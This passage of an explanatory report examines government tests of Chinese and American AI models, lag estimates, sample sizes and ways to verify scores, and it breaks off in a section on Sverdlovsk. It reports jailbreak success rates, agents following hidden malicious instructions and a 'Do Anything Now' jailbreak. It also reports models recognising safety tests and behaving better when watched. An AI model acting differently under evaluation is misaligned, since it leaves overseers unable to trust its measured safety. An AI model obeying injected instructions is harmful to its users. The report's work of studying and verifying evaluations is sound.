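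The September 2025 results were the most damaging to a Chinese developer. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyberattack tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow hidden malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. NIST's announcement doesn't include the two rates behind that ratio, and a difference between 0.5% and 6% would matter much less than one between 5% and 60%.

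Kimi K2 Thinking was closer to the American models, at least in some subjects. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4 by 93.1% to 82.2% on one set of advanced school mathematics problems and by 84.3% to 66.7% on another. But it lost to Opus 4 on both cyber tests and on software engineering. CAISI had also expanded its political questions since September and warned readers not to compare the new political scores with the old ones.

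CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested about two months. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

Most of V4 Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6 comes from three of the nine tests. These scores are from NIST's page on the evaluation.

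| Test | Can outsiders run it? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Yes | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
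| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro won four of the seven public tests and lost both non-public ones by wide margins. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the obvious place for an outsider to start, because it is the only public test with a large gap in scores. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's score there from a subset of the challenges, so a full run would provide new information. The ARC Prize Foundation could check CAISI's figure for ARC-AGI-2, the set of abstract puzzles it created. Readers still have to trust CAISI's result for PortBench.

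None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, although an automated system that searched for new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that required it to build working attacks. Its safeguards evidently respond to how a request is worded, so a repeat that used only the short requests would make the model look much safer than one that included the longer tasks.

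Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight attacker. It reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, the most capable American models took full control in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

### Objections to the comparisons

The choice of American models for comparison can change the conclusion, especially on cost. In September 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it excluded American models that were significantly weaker on public tests or significantly more expensive per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

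V4 Pro looks far cheaper in UK AISI's comparison than in CAISI's. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Both comparisons are reasonable. CAISI's is more useful to a buyer who would otherwise choose the cheapest adequate American model, and UK AISI's is more useful to one who needs hacking skill at the level of Opus 4.5.

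CAISI's safeguard tests have a similar problem. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters and the Chinese models without added filters. It explains that a company hosting a Chinese model on its own servers would get no such filters. The comparison is fair for those companies, but it is less informative about people who use the developer's own service. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's service might give different results.

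Private tests are harder to defend to a sceptic, because outsiders can't tell whether PortBench is a fair test or happens to suit American models. The usual argument for private tests is that developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. *How far behind are open models* gives this argument some independent support. Across nine public and eight private benchmarks, it finds that open models trail closed ones by roughly 4–6 months on the public tests and 8–10 on the private ones. CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 Pro is in line with the private result, so CAISI's private tests probably aren't unusually harsh.

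CAISI also wrote in May 2026 that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results. Committing in advance is the right answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but the evaluation doesn't include a dated copy of the list, so outsiders can't confirm the claim. CAISI could easily fix this by publishing the list before its next evaluation.

The Commerce Department's framing made the first evaluation look partisan. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", and "adversary AI" appeared in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). NIST's announcement also uses the phrase to describe CAISI's official task, so the slant went beyond one politician's remark. The pages on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro are plainer and don't quote a cabinet secretary.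 A hostile label doesn't change how many tasks a model solved, but it is a good reason to check which tests and comparisons an institution chose.

### Do other testers get the same results?

Testers outside the US government have also found weak jailbreak resistance in DeepSeek's models. Neo Research, a safety testing laboratory in Singapore, got DeepSeek's V4 Pro to ignore its safety training with a three-year-old prompt called "Do Anything Now", according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted the same prompt. Concordia AI had earlier found that only the Claude and GPT families scored consistently well against jailbreaks. These results support the broader claim that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, but they don't reproduce CAISI's 94% figure because the models and attacks differ.

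Exact scores often differ even when testers broadly agree. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* pointed out that the official scores were about 69% and 85%. CAISI had explained that it averages the tasks differently from the ARC Prize Foundation. Both American models scored about six points lower with CAISI's method, so their ranking didn't change. But mixing the two sets of figures can be misleading, because comparing CAISI's 46% for V4 Pro with the official score for Opus 4.6 would widen the gap from 17 points to about 23.

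The published scores for a benchmark often come from more than one tester. According to an appendix to *How far behind are open models*, one independent tester ran every model in a comparable way for six of the 17 benchmarks used. Seven had some significant problem, and the other four relied largely on scores that developers or other people had submitted. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote this appendix, with light human editing, so the count needs checking too. Still, it suggests that scores on a public benchmark are often less comparable than they look, even without political pressure.

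### How far behind are Chinese models?

People often compare CAISI's eight-month estimate with two shorter ones. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4–7 months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Much of the difference disappears when the estimates are broken down by model and subject.

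| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | No estimate | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

CAISI based its figures for GLM-5.2 on the release dates of the American models it judged similar. For cyber skill, that model was Opus 4.6. UK AISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, using 70 short tasks of its own with five attempts at each. The two governments' institutes used different tests and reached the same answer, which is better evidence than either result alone, but they work together, so they aren't fully independent.

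The subject and length of the tasks explain part of the remaining difference. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind it in the simulated network, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

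CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but the two figures describe different models measured on different scales. The May estimate gave a fifth of the weight to abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly. In July, CAISI left that subject out and added ExploitBench. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that China was catching up.

The rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another also matters. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for chance, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated each model's overall score. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples.

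This rule is generous to open-weight models. If Epoch AI had required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. Under this rule, poor data can also make the lag look shorter, because less certain scores make it harder to show that the older leader was better.

*How far behind are open models* instead measures the time between the first closed model to pass a given score and the first open model to pass it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. The method is simple, but a lucky run can make a model appear to pass a score early. Testers usually run more closed models, so lucky runs are more likely among them, which could lengthen the apparent lag.

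The choice of tests can also raise or lower the estimates. Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Its index also leaves out models that leading companies have not released. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. Later in the year, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skill at 6–7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

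Sources also disagree about whether open-weight models are catching up. UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, but those earlier figures come from internal tests that outsiders can't check. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap across all subjects had grown since January 2025. Both could be right if open-weight models are gaining in hacking but losing ground elsewhere.

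All of these estimates can be explained without assuming bad faith. A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary for the first half of 2026, with the lower figures for public tests and short tasks and the higher ones for private tests and long tasks. An estimate well outside that range would deserve closer checking.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an institute reports that attackers succeed in hijacking a model in 10% of trials, and an outsider repeats the test and gets 16%. Whether this is a real disagreement depends on the number of trials. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent trials, the standard error of the difference is

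√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 200 trials each, the institute saw 20 successes and the outsider 32. The standard error of the difference is √[(0.09 + 0.1344) / 200] ≈ 3.4 percentage points, so the gap of 6 points is 1.8 standard errors. If the true rates were identical, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 7% of repeats. This evidence is too weak to justify accusing the institute of cheating.

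With 1,000 trials each, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the same gap is 4 standard errors. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 repeats, so something must differ between the two tests, though it could still be the prompt or the hosting company.

Each side needs about 490 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 16%, at the usual 5% false-alarm threshold. Many AI tests are far smaller. For example, CAISI's set of malicious hacking requests has 30 questions. With 30 trials on each side, the same gap would be only 0.7 standard errors, so a repeat could detect only very large differences. The gap in the 2025 jailbreak result, 94% against 8%, is large enough to detect with a small sample.

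Repeating a few tasks many times gives less information than running the same number of trials on different tasks. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks ten times each, and the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest. The 1,000 trials then give no more information than running each task once. If the outsider used 100 new tasks, the gap between 10% and 16% would be about 1.3 standard errors rather than 4. With the original tasks, a difference in difficulty couldn't explain the gap, and even a few changed results would be worth investigating.

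### When the model recognizes the test

More trials don't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In June 2026, Neo Research published results from a version of an Anthropic test that puts models in fictional situations where something threatens their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models.

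Published accounts differ on what these percentages measure. According to The Next Web, Kimi K2.6 recognized the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases. The announcement of a talk on the findings, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, mentions only that the model showed awareness in 60% of test instances. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) also defines evaluation awareness as recognition alone. This difference matters because a model can recognize a test without changing its responses.

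If recognizing a test changes how a model behaves, it can distort both the model's score and its ranking. Suppose three models would each do something harmful in 20% of the situations they believe are real, but never when they recognize a test. The example uses Neo Research's percentages for how often each model recognizes a test.

| Share of tests recognized | Harmful behaviour measured | Harmful behaviour in real use |
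|---|---|---|
| 17% | 17% | 20% |
| 60% | 8% | 20% |
| 80% | 4% | 20% |

Of three equally dangerous models, the one that is best at spotting tests looks about four times as safe as the one that is worst at it. An outsider who repeated the test 10,000 times would get the same misleading figures with more precision. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning, so the problem may grow as models improve.

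Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. In other experiments, researchers added or removed mentions of testing in models' written reasoning and found only small effects. How much awareness distorts results probably depends on the model and the test.

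With transcripts, outsiders could count how often a model mentions being tested and compare its behaviour in those runs with the rest. They could also repeat the test with a new, more realistic scenario, which the model is less likely to recognize than one that has been public for a year. If harmful behaviour became much more common, the original test probably understated it. If it stayed the same, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

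## Can a result be verified when the model or the test is secret?

CAISI's PortBench scores are hard to check because CAISI keeps the tasks private and the American developers keep their models' weights (the trained parameters) private. A third party that trusts neither side, such as a foreign government or a hospital, needs to establish that the developer supplied the model it named, that CAISI used the tasks it had settled on, and that the score came from running that model on those tasks.

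Several methods can help, but they differ in the resources they need, how well they work today and whom the third party still has to trust.

### Fixing the files in advance

The simplest tool is a commitment, which means publishing a fingerprint of a file while keeping the file itself secret. A cryptographic hash function makes the fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. A tester can publish the fingerprint of its question file in March, show the file to an inspector in September, and so prove that the questions didn't change in between. A developer can do the same with its model's weights.

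Short files need extra protection because outsiders can guess their contents. If an institute committed to the single word "unsafe", anyone could hash "safe" and "unsafe" and see which one matched the published hash. The institute can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping the number secret until it reveals the file.

One fingerprint can also cover a long list. The institute hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show later that an item was on a list of a million, the institute needs to reveal only that item and about 20 fingerprints, since 2^20 is just over a million.

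Commitments take almost no effort to make, and the third party has to trust only the hash function and the date of publication. But a tester could commit to a good set of questions and then invent the score. The other methods provide evidence that the result came from the committed files.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. Software first converts the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints, which produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer then runs the test as usual and makes a proof for each question, showing that weights with the published fingerprint produce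 the given output from the given input.

The developer can release all the proofs with the answers visible, which lets outsiders calculate other figures from the same data, such as the error rate for a particular group of people. Alternatively, the developer can make one more proof that checks all the others and reveals only the total score. This keeps the answers private, but outsiders can't look for patterns in them, and somebody still has to audit the scoring code.

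In 2024, generating proofs was far too slow to be practical for real language models. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had only 250,000 parameters, and one proof took about 46 minutes. Each word fragment the model generated needed its own proof, although several computers could make the proofs in parallel.

The time needed to produce a proof has since fallen very quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reported 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model, plus roughly half an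 hour to commit to the weights.

Two much faster systems followed in November. In *Sable*, a preprint from the company MoonMath.ai, Solberg (2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's speed as about 110 tokens per second on one GPU.

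| System | Model size | Text covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | One generated token | 2,781 s |
| zkLLM, measured in 2026 | 7 billion | One run | 388 s |
| *zkLLMPoT*, October 2026 | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 s |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion, about 17 billion per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, averaged over a batch |

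These systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table is more useful for seeing the trend than for ranking the systems. Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a stretch of text. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, but it isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof leaks a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so he recommends Sable for open-weight models.

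FlashProve is already practical for a multiple-choice test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and each fills the system's 1,024-token window. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU would make the proofs in about 2.6 hours. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes. Checking them, at 17 seconds each, would take just under five hours on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.

The tests that governments worry about most are much longer. One attempt at UK AISI's simulated company network can use 100 million tokens, which would take ten and a half days to prove at FlashProve's speed. FlashProve couldn't prove such an attempt at all, because it can't handle more than 1,024 tokens of context, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Somebody would also have to prove that the simulated network responded as it should have.

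The program that makes the proof needs both the weights and the questions, so if the developer runs it, the developer sees the questions and the tester can't safely use them again. South and colleagues suggest publishing only a fingerprint of a private test, but they concede that a score on unknown questions means little by itself. Proofs therefore work best when the weights are secret and the tester doesn't need to reuse the questions.

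Second, FlashProve and Sable don't prove runs of the model that people normally use. Ordinary AI services use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how many requests it handles together. The proofs need exact whole numbers, so both systems replace the model with a whole-number version. For FlashProve, Solberg reports that the two versions' top choice for the next token differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout if the differences were independent. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched the whole-number model.

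This matters less for a total score than for a single reply. With Sable, two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and within 1.7 on school mathematics. A tester could accept that error for many purposes, but not for deciding whether a developer had secretly swapped in a very similar model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the ordinary floating-point run instead, by checking a random sample of its steps and allowing for rounding. This would remove the need for the stand-in, but the paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its zero-knowledge demonstrations used models of 4 billion parameters or fewer.

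### Running the test inside protected hardware

Protected hardware can keep both the model and the test secret. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract, and uses it to sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running.

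Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version for AI safety tests. It works like this:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the key and the image's fingerprint.
2. The developer and the tester each check the signature and confirm that the image is one they have inspected.
3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them. The tester does the same with the questions and scoring code.
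4. The enclave takes fingerprints of everything it received, runs the test and produces a single total.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the model, code and questions to that total, and the enclave posts it to a public log.

The third party sees the fingerprints and the score. The output should be a single total, because scoring code that could print long answers might leak parts of the weights. The statement should also cover any standing instructions given to the model, known as the "system prompt". *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes the system prompt in its attestation, along with the model, the inputs and the output.

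The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It ran at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. The enclave run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but that figure matches the run without the enclave. Compression and a shorter context lowered the model's general knowledge score from 58.9% to 51.4%, so the attested result was genuine but understated the original model's performance.

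Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Protected hardware would then be much cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof and could run longer tests. But at the time of their paper, these GPUs couldn't protect a model spread across several chips, which ruled out the largest models.

Secure enclaves require trust in the chip's manufacturer. Anyone with the chip's secret key could sign a false statement, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. This is a serious objection for tests between rival countries. A Chinese institute that accepted attestations from an American chip would have to believe that no US agency had obtained the key or knew of a hidden flaw. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would make the score harder to forge, since a forger would have to break all of them.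 But it would also make the secrets less safe, because a single broken chip could leak the weights.

### A data centre that both sides trust

If neither side trusts the other's chips, they could build a data centre that both can inspect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024), of the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a mutually trusted data centre as one that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak what runs inside it. For an evaluation, one side might bring the model weights and the other the test questions. Both would guard the building, and only the agreed result would leave.

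The difficulty is getting both sides to trust the hardware. In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rivals might come to trust the same device. These guarantees are promises about what an AI chip will do, enforced by a second, secure processor beside it. The two sides could review an existing design together, though some people suspect that the US National Security Agency once hid weaknesses in encryption standards that experts had reviewed. They could also design a new device together and justify every choice to each other.

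A third option needs less cooperation. Each side builds its own secure processor to the same specification, every output passes through both, and the device locks if their results differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would then give its maker little advantage. Both sides would still need a casing around the processors that they trust, perhaps made by putting one side's casing inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie hope this would raise the cost of security only modestly, for example from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

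Inspectors would also closely examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). With ten tampered devices, the chance falls to 1%. Sampling therefore protects well against large-scale cheating but poorly against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model. A small data centre used only for evaluations could avoid this problem by examining every device.

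### Re-running a sample of the work

A checker who has a safe place to run the model doesn't need to repeat everything. Suppose an institute logged 2,000 test runs and 5% of the entries are false. A checker who re-runs 60 entries chosen at random will find at least one false one with probability

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Sampling works well here because the cheating is fairly common. If only 1% of the entries were false, the checker would need to re-run 299 for the same 95% chance. If only one of the 2,000 entries were false, 60 re-runs would have a 3% chance of finding it. One false entry can matter a great deal, for example if a model takes over a simulated network once in ten attempts and the institute records ten failures. The checker should re-run all ten of those attempts and use random sampling only for large sets of similar runs.

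The 95% figure also depends on the log.

- *The institute must fix the log before the checker chooses.* Publishing the root of a Merkle tree does this. Otherwise, the institute could correct the 60 chosen entries and leave the other false ones alone.
- *The institute must be unable to predict or influence the choice.* If it knew which entries the checker would pick, it could keep those honest.
- *The log must include every run.* A checker who re-runs entries from an incomplete log may find that all of them match, even though the institute left out every embarrassing one.
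- *Each entry must contain enough to repeat the run.* That means fingerprints of the model and questions, the settings, the software version, any random numbers, and the responses of any tools or websites that the model used. If the institute has lost the details of a chosen entry, the checker should count it as false.
- *A re-run must be able to expose a false entry.* If it does so only half the time, each draw has a 2.5% chance of catching the institute instead of 5%, and the overall chance falls from 95% to 78%.

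Rounding differences make the last condition harder to meet, because an honest re-run can produce different text. It is better to compare the model's internal numbers. MATS, a research training programme, lists a method called Activation-DiFR that stores compact fingerprints of those numbers during the original run. With two output tokens, it could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. The method is promising for catching a swapped or compressed model, but the checker must have the model's weights.

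Choosing the sample at random is also harder than it sounds. If no outsider is available to choose, software can derive the sample from a hash of the log, but a dishonest institute could then keep making trivial changes to the log and rehashing it until the sample missed every false entry. Song allows for up to 2^64 such attempts. With that many, a checker would need a sample of about 920 instead of 60 to keep the 95% chance of catching a false entry in the 5% example. A public lottery held after the institute has published its log would take much less work.

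Song's own system samples steps within a single reply. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and never fail the check. Lowering the limit on skipped computation from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Song argues that the default settings should catch realistic cheats, such as switching to a cheaper model, because these corrupt nearly all of the computation.

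*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* shows how fast sampling can be. Its method commits to all the intermediate numbers in a run, then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for the model on which zkLLM took 388 seconds. But each check reveals some weights, so a developer with a closed model would have to limit the number of checks.

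### What is ready, and what needs years of work

Two surveys of verification between rival states give cautious assessments of the technology. Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they examined would need years of research and development. They expected simple versions of evaluation inside protected hardware to be available soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded government. They stressed that physical access can often replace missing technology, since inspectors can watch a machine they can't yet verify remotely.

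*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organization RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use outside devices that record the data passing between chips or the power they use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. States could start using the human methods with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and the paper lists the "trusted clusters" needed for re-running work among the things still to be built.

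This work addresses a harder problem than most readers of a CAISI report have in mind, which is how to catch a government that is hiding large AI projects across thousands of chips. Checking one declared test of one declared model is much easier, and an ordinary company that wants a trustworthy score may not need protection against a foreign intelligence service.

| Method | Whom or what the third party must trust | Cost | State in late 2026 |
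|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The hash function and the publication date | Almost none | Ready to use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | About 70 to 95 times normal GPU time with FlashProve | Prototypes for short texts and whole-number models |
| Protected hardware | The chip manufacturer | About 48 times a GPU in the 2025 prototype; perhaps 5 times with protected GPUs | Prototype on a small model |
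| Joint data centre | The inspectors and the jointly checked devices | A guarded building with its own hardware | Proposal |
| Re-running a sample | The log's completeness and whoever does the re-running | A small share of the original work | Usable wherever the checker can run the model |

The surveys are already out of date on zero-knowledge proofs. According to Infobae, Anthropic reports that FlashProve can prove 110 tokens per second on a Llama model, while an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. A start-up called Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but it hasn't published its code. It labels its benchmarks as early "alpha" results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

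None of this is a working service yet. Anthropic calls FlashProve an unmaintained research artifact, according to Ticong, and hasn't announced any plan to use it in its commercial products. Its researchers proved the protocol secure in Lean, a formal verification system, but that guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the fast program that checks the proofs. Help Net Security reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A constrained institution that adopted such a system would need outsiders to audit the code as well as the proofs.

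### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof or attestation shows that a particular computation produced a particular result, but not that the test was any good. South and colleagues say that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a model recognizes a test and behaves better than usual, its score will be misleading even though the proof is valid.

A proof also doesn't show that the public uses the model that the tester examined. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing, commit to its weights, and serve a different one. To rule this out, users need evidence that the replies they receive came from weights with the same fingerprint. FlashProve is meant to supply this evidence, and Schnabl and colleagues' design does so by serving the tested model from an enclave. South and colleagues suggest an approach that needs less computation, in which a user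 who receives a suspicious reply can challenge the developer to prove which model produced it.

A model can behave differently in testing and in public use even when the weights are the same. If a tester has switched off the model's system-level safeguards, as UK AISI and CAISI did for the American models, the public service could run weights with the same fingerprint and still refuse many requests that the tested set-up accepted. A useful attestation would therefore have to cover the filters and standing instructions too.

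The most important gap in verification for a politically constrained institution is selective release. An institute that ran a safety test five times could prove that the model passed once and never mention the four failures.

### Registering tests in advance

If an institution commits to a list of planned tests before it runs any of them, others can detect whether its later report leaves any out. Many medical journals similarly won't publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients.

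For each AI test, the list would include the model and version, the fingerprint of the questions, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the expected reporting date. The institution would publish the list before running the tests. For every entry, it would then report the result, say that the test was cancelled or explain why it is withholding the result. If it registers twelve tests and reports five, readers know that seven are missing and can ask about each one.

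Some plans have to stay secret, for example because a developer hasn't announced the model. The institution can then publish a separate fingerprint for each of the twelve tests, with a random number added to each file so that nobody can guess its contents. When it reports five tests, it publishes those five files. Readers can see that seven files are still secret without learning which models they concern, and an inspector with security clearance can read those seven. A single fingerprint for the whole list would be less useful because it would hide the number of tests.

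Readers can't rely on the publication date if officials can remove the page. The Commerce Department's announcement of its testing agreements disappeared within a week, so an institution should post its fingerprints in several places, including some outside its own government's control. CAISI could have posted fingerprints this way to support its claim that it chose its benchmarks in advance, without revealing any PortBench tasks.

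Registration makes silence more informative, although it can't force an official to release anything. In the earlier example of an institution that withholds only adverse results, silence raised the estimated chance of danger to 77% if readers knew that a test had taken place, but to 34% if they knew only that the institution tested one model in four. Readers could infer from an entry on a public register that a test had probably taken place, though they would have to allow for tests that the institution planned but never ran.

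A dishonest institution could still try a test privately and register it only if the result was convenient. It could also register vague entries such as "cyber evaluation of a frontier model", which almost any result would satisfy, or commit to several different lists and reveal only the one that suited it. Precise entries on a single numbered public register would address the last two tricks.

The private trial run is harder to prevent. A developer that gives the institution access to a closed model can keep its own record of when the tests took place, and a mismatch with the register would suggest a private run. For a model that anyone can download, no such record exists outside the institution. Checkers would have to compare the computing time the institution used with the time its registered tests required, a smaller version of the "compute accounting" that Baker and colleagues propose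 for whole data centres.

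## How can an incident report be checked?

Checkers can't rerun an incident the way they can rerun an evaluation, so they depend on what the incident left behind, such as logs, messages and damaged systems. The organization that reports the incident often holds most of this evidence, and it may also be to blame.

### Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US agencies suspected that a military laboratory in the city had released spores into the air. People can catch anthrax by eating infected animals, and when Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American scientists in 1988, some of them found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later disproved it.

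Meselson and colleagues published their correction in the journal *Science* in 1994. They mapped where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979. Most of these places lay in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people fell ill. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they ate it, not mainly downwind of the laboratory.

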